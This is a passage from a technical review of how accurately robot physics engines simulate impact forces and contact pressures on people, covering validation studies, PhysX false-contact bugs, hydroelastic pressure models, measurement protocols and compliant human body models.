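An average error of 1.4 to 2.5 cm is good for a tumbling cube. The simulated cube bounced too little in Drake and Bullet, so it occasionally slid where the real one had bounced, then came to rest on a different face. Those tosses account for much of the spread in the rotation errors, which have a standard deviation of about 20°.

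The fitted parameters do not reliably describe the cube and table. A tilt test gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, while the fits range from 0.10 to 0.36. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each engine may need a different value to make up for effects its contact law leaves out. In *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017) also found the fitted parameters of six rigid contact models hard to interpret physically.

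MuJoCo produced longer contacts with lower peak forces than the other two engines, and the cube sank deeper into the table. Acosta and colleagues could remove this effect for a single toss by tuning, but no setting improved the average over all tosses. The lower peaks fit the previous section's estimate that MuJoCo's defaults give 25 N where the spring formula gives 100 N. However, the experiment did not measure the force on the table, so it cannot show which engine came closest to the real peak.

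For the jumps, they started each simulation just before landing, replayed the measured motor torques, and compared 50 milliseconds of motion around the impact. This time MuJoCo had a lower error score than Drake, 30.0 against 38.0. They left Bullet out because it cannot natively represent the inertia that motors and gearboxes add to a joint. They also tried Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's PhysX-based simulator for robot learning, on their data and found its accuracy quite poor. At the time, users could not change Isaac Gym's compliance settings.

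Many different settings fitted the motion almost equally well. On the cube data, all three engines were mostly insensitive to stiffness above a certain threshold, and on the jumps MuJoCo's error hardly depended on stiffness at all. Acosta and colleagues conclude that engineers don't need to identify contact parameters extensively. This is reasonable for motion, but not for peak force. The stiffness range searched for the cube in Drake went up to 100,000 N/m, about nine times the fitted value, and by the spring formula a contact that stiff would produce three times the peak force.

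### Why motion says little about peak force

The velocity after a contact depends on the total impulse, which in the reference impact is 0.27 N s whether the force rises to 100 N over 4 milliseconds or stays much lower over 20. The hand's position also depends slightly on the timing. If the impulse arrives 5 milliseconds later on average, the hand ends up about 2 mm behind. That difference would be hard to detect among average errors of 14 mm or more, in recordings with a frame only every 6.8 milliseconds.

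If the cube lands squarely on one corner at 1 m/s, the contact laws in the previous section give a peak force of about 60 N with Drake's fitted settings, 27 N with Bullet's and 18 N with MuJoCo's. The Bullet figure assumes that its stiffness and damping act as a compliant contact. Drake and Bullet match the recorded motion about equally well, but their estimated peaks differ by about a factor of two, so validating a simulator on trajectories does not validate its peak forces.

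The Cassie data are somewhat more informative, because they include velocities sampled 2,000 times a second. Both engines reproduced how quickly the pelvis slowed during landing, which depends on the force acting on it. But the pelvis sits on sprung legs, which would smooth out a brief spike in force at the foot.

Tests on robot arms have also concentrated on velocity. In *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation*, van Steen, Stokbroekx and colleagues (2024) ran 450 trials in which one robot arm hit and pushed an object, or two arms grabbed one between them. They used AGX Dynamics, an industrial physics engine with hard contact, to predict the velocity after impact. The real velocity was difficult to measure because the arm vibrates after a blow and its controller starts correcting at once. So they gave the controller a range of target velocities and looked for the one at which its corrections cancelled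 out. The predictions were off by an average of 3.12% for pushing and 3.97% for grabbing.

This is an impressive result for a simulator with no stiffness or damping to tune. But the engine resolves the impact in a single time step, so it misses the transient in which the real arm slowed more than predicted and briefly lost contact before settling. *Predicting the Post-Impact Velocity of a Robotic Arm via Rigid Multibody Models* (2020) likewise removes the vibration that follows an impact before comparing a rigid model with a flexible one. That makes sense for planning a motion, but a force cost depends on the peak force, which occurs during the transient that both methods leave out.

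Comparing velocities is also a weak test of the robot's effective mass. When Van Steen and colleagues repeated their predictions without motor inertia, the average error rose only from 3.55% to 4.25%. In the reference impact, doubling the robot's effective mass from 5 to 10 kg raises the common speed by only 6%, because the hand is so much lighter than the robot. If the hand is clamped, the same change raises the peak force by 41%.

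### Direct comparisons of force

Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation*, made one of the few direct comparisons. A robot's left index finger tapped a flat surface three times, in MuJoCo and on the real robot, with the same commanded motion, starting position, controller gains and effort limit. The real surface contained a force sensor. The simulated and measured force curves differed by 5.287 N (root-mean-square error, a typical gap between the curves over the whole recording). The rest of their force data ranges from 0 to 20 N, so the gap is probably large relative to the force of the taps. They chose to train their force estimator on real measurements rather than simulated ones.

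The experiment covers one finger and three taps, and it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the contact model. Cha and colleagues list hardware compliance and actuator response as other possible causes. The error figure also combines errors in size and timing, so a simulated tap with the right peak would still score badly if it came slightly late. If the surface recorded 90 samples a second, as in their other force measurements, a contact as short as the reference impact could fall entirely between two samples.

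Comparisons are more favourable for robot fingertips with tactile sensors. *Tacmap* (2026) reports that the net force in a physics engine aligns well with the force estimated from a real sensor. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) also shows close agreement while a robot hand rotates an object, but it calculates the simulated force separately from the engine's contact solver, using a formula for rubber-like materials and the distance between sensor and object. Its result therefore supports that formula more than the solver. *Beyond Binary* (2026) found the sideways components of Isaac Lab's contact estimates unreliable at the fingertips and kept only the perpendicular one. These tests mainly involve sustained handling, where force balance helps the simulator. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, criticises most writing on the gap between simulated and real touch for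 attributing the gap to a cause without measuring it.

*Factory* (Narang, Storey and colleagues, 2022) simulated a robot tightening a nut in PhysX and compared its fingertip forces with those recorded from people using a wrench. The simulated forces fell in the middle of the human range. However, a gripper and a wrench load a nut differently. The comparison also matches overall distributions, not individual trials, so an engine could pass it and still get the force wrong for any particular motion.

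*Safe Robotic Grasping* (2017) compared ways of grasping an object to find which would cause the gentlest collision if a robot arm hit something while moving it. Depending on the grasp, peak forces ranged from about 100 to 130 N in simulation and from 13 to 17 N when a real arm struck an obstacle. The real obstacle was a water bottle that toppled over, so the absolute values are not comparable. The difference between the gentlest and roughest grasp was about 30% in both simulation and measurement, which suggests that a simulator may rank options correctly even when its forces are wrong. That would help a policy choose between two grasps, but a force cost with a threshold also needs accurate force values.

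Legged robots allow a cleaner test because a force plate can measure the ground force. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot pitch its body back and forth with its feet planted, and simulated the same motion with several leg models. Every model's pitch rate was within 5% of the measured rate, but the ground force was not. Adding the missing motor inertia and damping to the leg model cut the force error by 65%. A simulated contact force can therefore be wrong because of the robot model, even if the contact settings are right.

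*Validation of computer simulations of the HyQ robot* (2016) compared simulated and measured knee torques in a trotting four-legged robot and concluded that they were similar enough to test new behaviours in simulation. However, the torque peaks at touchdown of the left front foot appeared only in the measurements.

*Personalised 3D Human Digital Twin with Soft-Body Feet for Walking Simulation* (2024) comes closer to human contact by comparing the simulated ground force under a walking person with force-plate recordings. The soft feet seem to have delayed the simulated force, so the paper shifts the soft-foot curves in time before scoring them. A footstep is still much slower than a blow from a robot.

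### False contacts

All of these comparisons assume that the simulated bodies touch. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found that PhysX sometimes reports a deep overlap between objects that are well apart. Their auditing tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step of a simulated robot test. It flags objects that start moving at a contact faster than the robot or gravity could cause, and it can replay an episode exactly except for one changed setting.

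In one episode, a policy places a can inside a basket and lets go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out and the benchmark records a failure. Across 99 such contact artifacts in the same task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm between can and basket. In the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two pieces that PhysX reported as overlapping were a median of 15 mm apart when the step began.

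The cause is a fixed threshold in the collision detector. The simulator represents the can and basket as many small convex pieces, and PhysX looks for the closest points between two pieces with an algorithm called GJK. Part of this search uses triangles, and PhysX 5.3.1 discards a triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$ as too thin to be useful when

$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-7} ,$$

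with lengths in metres. The left side is the square of twice the triangle's area. A right triangle with two 1.8 cm sides already falls below the threshold, though it is perfectly usable. The search can then stop early with the wrong points, and the engine takes the far side of a piece for the surface in contact. The reported depth is the real gap plus the thickness of the piece.

PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to $2^{-46}$. When Zhou and colleagues fed the recorded positions to the collision code, the old threshold reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced and the new one produced none. The depths of four real contacts did not change. In new runs on five container tasks, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes with the new threshold, up from 89. Upgrading PhysX may not be straightforward, because SAPIEN, the simulator behind this benchmark, comes with its own copy, and two later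 releases still contained version 5.3.1.

Zhou and colleagues ran a separate stress test of how engines remove a deep overlap. They placed the can at 300 positions inside the basket, nearly all with a real overlap, and ran the simulation without a robot. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 m/s and travelled at least 4 cm.

| Engine and setting | Can thrown | Median exit speed | Time to remove overlap |
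|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 1.4 ms |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, default settings | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 38.6 ms |
| MuJoCo, time constant 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 10.6 ms |

Adding solver iterations, the usual remedy for an inaccurate contact, ejected the can faster. MuJoCo's default softness understates the peak of a light impact, but it helps here by spreading the correction over many steps. With its default settings, Bullet behaved much like MuJoCo, pushing the can out of a 20 mm overlap at about 1 m/s. Stronger error correction raised that speed to about 10 m/s.

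The lower threshold doesn't fix every artifact. In another PhysX test, a heavy cube landed on a light one, producing a real overlap that reached 32 mm, and the light cube shot out at 63 m/s under either threshold. A robot arm pressing a hand onto a table is a similar but probably much milder case. PhysX also reports false contacts when it runs on a graphics processor, and Zhou and colleagues have not yet found the cause.

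The audit concerns objects in containers, not people, and it measures speeds instead of forces. A rough calculation shows what the same error could do to a force cost. Suppose a gripper and a free hand are at rest near each other, with the masses of the reference impact, and PhysX reports a false overlap of 21.5 mm. To remove it in one 4-millisecond step, the solver has to separate them at 5.4 m/s, which takes

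$$\frac{0.536 \times 5.4}{0.004} \approx 720 \text{ N}.$$

With a limit of 280 N, the excess cost is 440, although the gripper never touched the hand. The reference impact, a real blow, has an excess cost of zero under the same limit. Capping the separation speed at 1 m/s would reduce the false force to 134 N, which is still above the 50 N discomfort threshold. No one appears to have published a test for this error in a simulated hand. The piece of basket wall that caused the false force in the episode above measured 12 by 20 by 15 mm, about the size of a fingertip.

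These spikes may also be harder to notice with a hand than with a can, because SimuGuard looks for objects that move suddenly. A hand fixed in place would not move, but the force would still enter the cost. Engineers could log the overlap alongside the force and look for steps where the overlap grows much more than the bodies have moved. They would still need to inspect the flagged cases. When people checked SimuGuard's flags on two other benchmarks, only 26% and 30% were real artifacts.

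### No force test for human contact

No published test appears to compare the peak force in MuJoCo, PhysX, Bullet or Drake with a measurement of a robot striking a person or a certified measuring device, apart from efforts to calibrate simulated manikins, which a later section covers. The newer engines Genesis and Newton seem to lack such a test too. This applies to a free hand that recoils, a hand briefly clamped against a surface, and a sustained press, although the last is less worrying because of force balance. Mulkana and colleagues trained their handover policy in PyBullet, and the best impact evidence for that engine still comes from a cube hitting a table.

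Most of what is needed to compare simulated impacts with measured ones already exists. Rustler and colleagues modeled their robot arm, the hanging buckets and the measuring device in PyBullet, and also struck the real buckets and device with the real arm. An engineer could add the foam padding to the simulated device, record the simulated contact force, and compare it with the 98 N average measured on the real device.

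*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* provides a larger set of 2,250 measured collisions by three robots, which anyone can download. The measurements include impulse and contact duration as well as force, which would help locate an error in a simulator. If the simulator matches the impulse but not the peak force, the error is probably in the contact law or time step. If the impulse is also wrong, the error may be in the robot's effective mass or its reaction to the collision.

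Comparing simulated and measured forces at a single arm pose would not be enough, because a physics engine tuned to match the force at one pose could still be far off at another. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) drove two robot arms down onto a measuring device at different places in the arms' workspace. The impact force varied by more than 100%, and it was generally higher close to the robot's base and low in the workspace.

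## Why contact pressure is harder to simulate than force

Contact pressure depends on the area that carries a force and on how the force is distributed across that area. If the flat side of a gripper pushes on a hand with 15 N over 16 cm², the average pressure is about 0.94 N/cm². If the end of a bolt delivers the same 15 N over 0.25 cm², the average is 60 N/cm², but a force cost is the same for both contacts.

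For the forearm muscle, TS 15066 limits transient contact to 320 N and 360 N/cm², according to COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021), a test protocol from a European project on robot safety. If the edge of a metal bracket strikes a forearm with 100 N over a strip 20 mm long and 1 mm wide (0.2 cm²), the force is less than a third of its limit, but the average pressure is 500 N/cm². Any force above 72 N over this area exceeds the pressure limit. A force cost with a threshold of 320 N would assign this impact a cost of zero.

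### Contact points have no area

Most robot-learning engines return forces at a few points. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026), a simulation framework for factory robots, lists the contact settings of seven earlier benchmarks. All seven resolve contact at points, and six build their objects from convex pieces.

To get a pressure from such an engine, an engineer has to supply the area, for example by giving every contact point a fixed 1 cm². A 100 N press then produces 100 N/cm² if the engine returns one point, 25 N/cm² if it returns four and 12.5 N/cm² if it returns eight, although the physical contact is the same. Drake returns a single point for each pair of bodies, according to Drake's *Compliant Point Contact*, while MuJoCo can return eight for a pair of boxes. When a mesh meets a plane, Newton creates contacts from the mesh vertices below the plane, according to Newton's *Collisions*.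 A finer mesh therefore produces more points, at least until a later step thins them out.

Dividing the total force by the nominal area of the robot part avoids this problem but averages out local peaks. Suppose a 16 cm² gripper pad clamps a hand with 100 N, and a protruding screw head of 0.25 cm² carries half the load. The nominal pressure is 6 N/cm², but the pressure under the screw head is 200 N/cm². That exceeds the lowest quasi-static pressure limit for the hand, 190 N/cm², even though the total force is below the 140 N limit.

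A convex hull can remove the feature that causes the pressure peak. For example, a tool might touch the hand with two parallel ridges, each 20 mm long and 1 mm wide, with their outer edges 20 mm apart. The ridges have a combined area of 0.4 cm², so a 100 N press produces 250 N/cm². The tool's convex hull fills the gap between them with a flat face of 4 cm², which lowers the pressure to 25 N/cm². Newton's function for simplifying imported collision meshes uses convex hulls by default.

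### From a bed of springs to a pressure field

The elastic-foundation model is a simple way to compute a pressure. It treats soft material as a bed of independent springs on a rigid core. Where another body has pushed the surface in by a depth $\phi$, the pressure is

$$p = \frac{E}{H}\,\phi = \kappa\,\phi ,$$

where $H$ is the thickness of the soft layer, $E$ its elastic modulus and $\kappa$ its stiffness per unit area. Adding up the pressure over the contact gives a total force of $F = \kappa V$, where $V$ is the volume of the overlap, as Drake's *Estimation of Hydroelastic Parameters* derives. For a ball of radius $R$ pressed to a small depth $x$ into the layer, this means

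$$F = \pi \kappa R x^2, \qquad p_{\text{peak}} = \kappa x .$$

The peak is twice the average pressure, and it grows with the square root of the force.

*Velocity Level Approximation of Pressure Field Contact Patches* (Masterjohn, Guoy and colleagues, 2021) notes that existing elastic-foundation software needs very fine meshes and can miss a contact entirely if the mesh is coarse. *Hydrosoft* (2025) says that other models of contact patches often assume a circular patch with uniform pressure. That assumption would rule out the local peaks that a pressure cost has to detect.

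Elandt, Drumwright and colleagues (2019), in *A pressure field model for fast, robust approximation of net contact force*, developed a version that works with coarse meshes and arbitrary shapes. Drake's developers call it hydroelastic contact. Before the simulation starts, the software fills each soft body with a fixed pressure field, which is zero at the surface and rises to a maximum deep inside. When two bodies overlap, the engine looks for the surface inside the overlap on which the two fields are equal. This surface stands in for the real contact patch. It lies deeper inside the softer body, because that body's field rises more slowly. Drake then applies the damping from its point-contact force law at every point of the surface:

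$$p = p_e\,(1 - d\,v_n)_+ .$$

Here $p_e$ is the pressure from the fields, $d$ is the dissipation, $v_n$ is the speed at which the bodies separate (negative while they approach), and the subscript means that negative values count as zero. Integrating $p$ over the surface gives the force.

In this model, contact area affects force as well as pressure. Without damping, if the hand's stiffness of 75 N/mm in the reference impact corresponds to a flat contact of 4 cm², a robot part with a flat 4 cm² face produces the same 100 N as before, or 25 N/cm². For the 0.25 cm² end of a bolt, the stiffness is one sixteenth as large, so the peak force falls to 25 N while the pressure rises to 100 N/cm². Training a policy to minimize force would therefore favor hitting the hand with the bolt. Real skin would probably resist the bolt more than this, because the skin around the contact stretches and carries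 some of the load, an effect that Elandt and colleagues leave out.

### What each body needs

In Drake, a soft body needs a mesh of tetrahedra filling its volume, a hydroelastic modulus (the pressure at the deepest point), a dissipation value and friction coefficients. A rigid body needs only a surface mesh. At least one body in each pair must be soft, because two rigid bodies have no equal-pressure surface. *HydroelasticTouch* (2025), a simulator for tactile sensors, switches to ordinary point contact unless both bodies have hydroelastic parameters. If an engineer forgets to set these parameters on the hand, the simulation still runs but computes no pressure.

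The modulus is the hardest of these values to choose. Drake's documentation suggests starting from the material's Young's modulus, its stiffness when stretched, and offers two conversions. For a foam with a Poisson's ratio of 0.3, they multiply Young's modulus by similar factors, 1.3 and 1.1. For flesh, which is nearly incompressible, a Poisson's ratio of 0.49 gives factors of 17 and 1.3, so the choice of conversion could change the simulated stiffness of a hand by a factor of 13.

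The body's shape also matters, because $H$ is the distance from the surface to the deepest point of the field. A slab-shaped hand 3 cm thick needs a modulus of about 2.8 MPa to give the 75 N/mm over 4 cm² assumed above. A finger half as thick with the same modulus would be twice as stiff per unit area.

Dissipation can also raise the peak force. The previous estimates for Drake used dissipation values up to 2 s/m and stayed near 100 N. At 20 s/m, which Drake's documentation gives as typical, the reference impact peaks at about 188 N, or 47 N/cm² on the 4 cm² face.

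### Computing cost and time steps

The original method needed an integrator that adjusts its own time step, which most robot simulators lack. Masterjohn and colleagues adapted it to fixed steps by turning each polygon of the contact surface into a point contact with stiffness

$$k_i = g\,A_i ,$$

where $A_i$ is the polygon's area and $g$ describes how quickly the pressure rises with depth. If a finer mesh splits a polygon in two, each half gets half the stiffness and the total stays the same, unlike in PhysX's compliant contact.

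Finer meshes take longer to simulate because they produce more contacts. Masterjohn and colleagues simulated a robot arm flipping a pancake with a spatula. The coarsest mesh produced about 230 contacts per time step and the finest about 1,500. Solver time grew roughly as the number of contacts raised to the power of 1.3, so the finest mesh took about eleven times as long. The robot completed the task at every resolution, even when the mesh was so coarse that the round spatula handle looked like a box. That is encouraging for manipulation, but a box has edges that a cylinder lacks, so its peak pressure on a hand could be quite different.

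Long time steps can make the simulated pressure on thin bodies wrong. At 60 steps per second, the robot in the reference impact covers more than half the thickness of a 15 mm finger in one step. It could pass the middle of the finger, where the pressure is highest, before the engine detects a contact. Past the middle, the simulated pressure falls as the robot moves deeper. Drake leaves out the parts of the contact surface where this happens.

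### Newton and other recent engines

Newton 1.0, which NVIDIA announced in 2026, includes hydroelastic contact modeled on Drake's, according to NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics*. Newton replaces Drake's tetrahedra with a signed distance field, a grid that stores each point's distance from the body's surface. This suits the graphics processors that usually run robot-learning simulations.

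The feature is off by default, and a user has to enable it on both bodies in a pair. Each body also needs a distance field and a stiffness per unit area, which Newton calls `kh`. The default `kh` is $10^{10}$ Pa/m. On a flat 4 cm² face, that is 4,000 N/mm, over fifty times the stiffness assumed for the hand, and by the spring formula the reference impact would peak at about 730 N. Values from Drake can't be reused directly, because when two bodies have equal stiffness, Newton's combined stiffness is that same value, while Drake's is half of it.

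Several settings that save time or memory can blur or miss a pressure peak. A distance field with 64 cells along a 20 cm tool has cells about 3 mm wide, which is too coarse for a 1 mm edge. Newton's documentation describes detecting collisions once per frame as common in hydroelastic scenes, but at 60 frames per second a blow as short as the reference impact can start and end between two frames. Newton also reduces each patch to a few representative contacts, selected for their spread and penetration depth. This should favor the deepest points, but it discards the detail between them. Newton does not output the full contact surface by default, so a researcher who wants a pressure cost has to turn that output on. NVIDIA's example code leaves it off, whereas Drake's *Hydroelastic Contact* tutorial shows how to read out and display the contact results.

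Deformable surfaces are the most detailed option. A finite-element model divides the material into small elements and computes how each one deforms, but Elandt and colleagues estimate that this generally takes orders of magnitude longer than simulating rigid contact. Simulators of soft tactile sensors often use a simpler method. *Tac2Real* (2026) describes TacSL as measuring penetration at sample points on the sensor surface and converting each depth into a force, without computing how the material between the points deforms. Like an elastic foundation, this method misses how pressing on one spot pulls on the skin around it.

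### Evidence for the simulated pressures

Elandt and colleagues tested their pressure-field model against a finite-element simulation in which a rigid wavy surface pressed into a soft layer. When the surface was flat, the forces were identical. When only the crests touched, the model's force was 23% too low. The model is therefore least accurate for the narrow contacts that matter most for pressure limits. Because the comparison used total forces, it doesn't show how large the error in peak pressure was.

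Other tests check how pressure affects motion. Masterjohn and colleagues simulated a coin sliding and spinning to a stop, a motion that depends on how friction acts across the coin's face, and came within 1.3% of the theoretical result. *HolidayFactory 1.0*, whose simulator extends Newton's contact model, compared a simulated robot fingertip with a more precise calculation of the same pressure law. Neither test used measured pressures.

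*HolidayFactory 1.0* does cite measurements on a silicone fingertip that suggest a linear pressure law is too simple. As the indentation grew from 1.6 to 4.3 mm, the force rose from 1.1 to 11.7 N and the contact area from 48 to 87 mm². The average pressure therefore rose from 2.3 to 13.4 N/cm², nearly sixfold, while the depth grew by a factor of 2.7. For a rounded contact, the linear law would raise the average pressure only in proportion to the depth. The framework offers a law that stiffens as the material compresses:

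$$p = k_h\,x\left[1 + \beta\left(\frac{x}{\ell}\right)^2\right] ,$$

where $x$ is the depth, $k_h$ the initial stiffness per unit area, and $\beta$ and $\ell$ set how strongly and how soon the stiffening sets in. Someone still has to fit these values to a real hand. No published study appears to compare a pressure map from Drake or Newton with one measured in a robot collision.

### Measuring real pressure

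ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) specifies how to measure and analyze forces and pressures in human–robot contacts. It also covers what characteristics the measuring device should have, but doesn't prescribe a design. It applies to robots in professional use and excludes consumer and medical robots, though its methods may suit them too.

COVR's protocol describes a typical measuring device, in which the robot strikes a thin pressure-sensing foil on a rubber-like pad. The pad sits on a plate backed by a spring, with a force sensor behind the spring. For the hand, the protocol recommends a 7 mm pad of hardness 70 Shore A and a spring of 75 N/mm. It specifies the same pad for the face, the chest and four other body regions, and changes only the spring. For a given force, the device should therefore record roughly the same pressure when set up for the face as for the chest.

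The foil may have an error of up to 10%, and its reading can shift with temperature and humidity. It records a single image of the highest pressures, so nobody can filter out a brief spike afterwards, whereas the protocol filters the force signal at 200 Hz. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021), the companion protocol for clamping, warns that rough surfaces create small areas of very high pressure and recommends covering the foil with a microfiber cloth up to 0.5 mm thick. However, the cloth might also soften the sharp edge that the test should detect.

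Whether a robot passes can depend on sensor resolution. The bracket edge from the forearm example presses with 500 N/cm² over a strip 1 mm wide. If the foil has cells 2 mm wide, a cell that contains the strip's full width averages it with an equally wide unloaded area and records 250 N/cm², which is below the 360 N/cm² limit. If the strip lies half in each of two rows of cells, each row records 125 N/cm². The protocol then smooths the image to reduce noise, which lowers an isolated peak further.

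The device's own dynamics also affect the reading. In *Considerations on the Dynamics of Biofidelic Sensors*, Samarathunga, Valori and colleagues struck one such device with a pendulum to estimate its natural frequency and damping. They note that measuring transient forces accurately requires a device with adequate bandwidth and balanced damping. A device with too little damping keeps vibrating after the blow and can overshoot the true peak, while one with too much responds too slowly and can miss part of a short peak.

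A further correction applies when the body part could recoil. The device stands on a rigid frame, so it records something closer to a clamped impact. COVR's protocol multiplies both the measured force and the measured pressure by

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{m_H}{m_H + m_R}} ,$$

where $m_H$ is the effective mass of the body part and $m_R$ that of the robot, which the protocol can estimate from the robot's speed, the peak force and the time to the peak. The protocol lists 5 kg for the hand, while the reference impact uses 0.6 kg from TS 15066. For a 5 kg robot, $R$ is 0.71 with the first value and 0.33 with the second, so the corrected pressure differs by a factor of two.

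Applying the same factor to force and pressure is also questionable for a rounded robot part, because the contact area shrinks as the force falls. By the elastic-foundation formula for a ball, halving the force lowers the peak pressure by only 29%, but the protocol would halve the pressure too. A researcher checking a simulator could avoid the correction by simulating the device on its rigid frame. They could also average the simulated pressure over cells the size of the foil's before taking the peak.

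## Compliant models of the human body

The force and pressure of a contact both depend on how the struck body yields, so a simulator needs a model of the person as well as the robot. The person is harder to model. *A model-based strategy for safety assessment of a robot arm* (2019) described methods for identifying a robot's parameters as well established and the validation of human contact models as ongoing research, and both descriptions are still roughly accurate.

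The available models range from a rigid dummy to full anatomy.

| Model of the person | What it corrects | What the engineer supplies | What it still omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shape or replayed motion | Only where contact occurs | Body shape, recorded motion | Recoil, compression |
| Rigid segments with passive joints | Recoil | Segment masses, joint ranges | Compression, muscle tension |
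| Spring or Hunt–Crossley layer | Compression, energy loss | Stiffness, damping and exponent per region | Load spreading |
| Soft shell on a skeleton | Load spreading | Shell elasticity, attachment stiffness and damping | Tissue layers, muscle tension |
| Finite-element tissue | Stress inside the tissue | Anatomy, a material law per tissue | Usually muscle tension and effects of speed |

These models return a force, pressure or stress. They don't predict pain or injury, so someone has to compare the result with a limit. Each model also describes one particular body, and an engineer has to change its parameters to represent another.

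### Rigid people

The simplest simulated person doesn't respond to contact at all. Human-Robot Gym, a set of reinforcement-learning environments, uses a human that mainly follows motion-capture recordings, according to *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). A body that follows a recording regardless of force behaves as if it had infinite mass. For the reference impact (a 5 kg robot striking a free 0.6 kg hand at 0.5 m/s), the spring formula then gives 306 N instead of 100 N. With a limit of 280 N, the excess cost is 26 when it should be zero.

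A replayed hand also keeps moving after it touches the robot. If a robot arm holds its position with a stiffness of 10 N/mm and a rigid hand advances 30 mm past first contact, the force reaches 300 N. A real person's arm would probably give way or stop. Replayed motion is fine for teaching a robot to keep its distance, but a poor basis for a cost on contact force.

Modeling the body as rigid segments with passive joints corrects the recoil. The physics engine calculates the effective mass of the struck part from the segment masses and the person's pose, as it does for the robot. According to *RCareWorld* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2022), Assistive Gym, a simulator for caregiving robots, builds its human models this way from simple shapes. The paper's own simulator, also called RCareWorld, gives each segment its usual share of body weight and takes the joint ranges from clinical data on six people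 with disabilities. The ranges matter because a limb at the end of its range can't swing any further, which increases its effective mass.

Rigid models of the human body take little compute to simulate, but they can miss contacts that soft bodies would make. *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (2026), which models a caregiver holding a baby, gives the examples of an arm cradling a head and a chest being compressed. A force cost for a robot that lifts or holds people would leave out any contacts the simulation misses.

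Passive joints also leave out muscle tension. Bracing can more than double the peak force, because more of the arm then recoils with the hand. RCareWorld can attach muscles to the skeleton, each with an active pull of

$$F_{\text{CE}} = a\,F_{\max}\,f_L\,f_V ,$$

where $a$ is the muscle's activation, $F_{\max}$ its strength, and $f_L$ and $f_V$ account for its length and speed of contraction. Adding muscles slowed the simulation only from 507 to 447 frames per second, so computing cost is not the obstacle. The obstacle is choosing $a$, since someone has to decide how hard and how soon a surprised person would tense each muscle.

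### A spring layer for each body region

Compliant models put a soft layer over the rigid segments. The simplest version, the Kelvin–Voigt model, is a spring and a damper in parallel. The damper resists in proportion to speed, so the force jumps at first touch. With a damping of 120 N s/m, the force in the reference impact starts at 60 N before the tissue has compressed, already above the 50 N discomfort threshold of Mulkana and colleagues.

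The Hunt–Crossley model removes the jump by making the damping grow with compression:

$$F = \kappa\,\varepsilon^{\beta} + \lambda\,\varepsilon^{\beta}\,\dot\varepsilon .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the compression, $\dot\varepsilon$ is its rate of change, $\kappa$ sets the stiffness, $\lambda$ sets the damping, and the exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly the tissue stiffens. *A Passive Variable Impedance Control Strategy with Viscoelastic Parameters Estimation* (2023), on robotic ultrasound scanning, states that exponents between 1.0 and 1.5 are generally better for soft materials such as biological tissue.

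The exponent matters most when a robot moves faster than it did in the tests used to fit the model. Without damping, all the energy of the impact goes into the tissue at maximum compression:

$$\frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon^{\beta+1}}{\beta+1} = \tfrac12 \mu v^2 , \qquad\text{so}\qquad F_{\text{peak}} \propto v^{\,2\beta/(\beta+1)} .$$

The peak force is proportional to the speed $v$ when $\beta = 1$ and to $v^{1.2}$ when $\beta = 1.5$. If both versions give 100 N at 0.5 m/s, then at 1.4 m/s the $\beta = 1$ version gives 280 N, equal to the transient limit for the hand, and the $\beta = 1.5$ version gives 344 N.

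Drake's point-contact law is the linear version with Hunt–Crossley damping. *Irrotational Contact Fields* (2023) uses the same form and says users often find it satisfactory, although its method also accepts stiffening laws. The linear form may well be enough for users who only need plausible motion, but the 64 N difference above would matter in a force cost.

The model can also produce an attractive force between the bodies when they separate quickly, because the damping term can then outweigh the spring term. *Dual Arm Impact-Aware Grasping through Time-Invariant Reference Spreading Control* (2022) uses an extended version of the model to avoid this. The effect on a force cost should be small, since the peak force comes earlier, during compression.

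Some evidence suggests that these models fit soft bodies. Samarathunga and colleagues describe a chest model that adjusts for height and weight, a back model with nine stiffness zones, and a test of a Hunt–Crossley variant on the abdomens of living people. *Force-Based Viscosity and Elasticity Measurements for Material Biomechanical Characterisation* (2025) compared the Kelvin–Voigt, Hunt–Crossley and dimensionality reduction models with forces that a robot arm measured on soft materials, and found dimensionality reduction preferable to the other two.

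Compliant models are rarely compared with blows to living people. *A design metric for safety assessment of industrial robot design* checks a contact model against earlier collision tests on volunteers' arms. The tests covered 17 collisions with four people, but the check uses only five collisions, all with the same person. The paper justifies this on the grounds that the model contains averaged stiffness values, so any one person is enough. This reasoning seems backwards, because a model of the average arm can match one arm by chance, and only the other three volunteers could show how far individuals depart from it.

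A spring layer takes very little computation, although a stiff one still needs short time steps. Like an elastic foundation, it doesn't model how pressing on one patch of skin pulls on the skin around it. The infant simulator approximates this effect by spreading each contact over nearby touch sensors with a fixed formula. That may be enough to imitate the sense of touch, but it doesn't change the force on the body.

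### Soft shells on a skeleton

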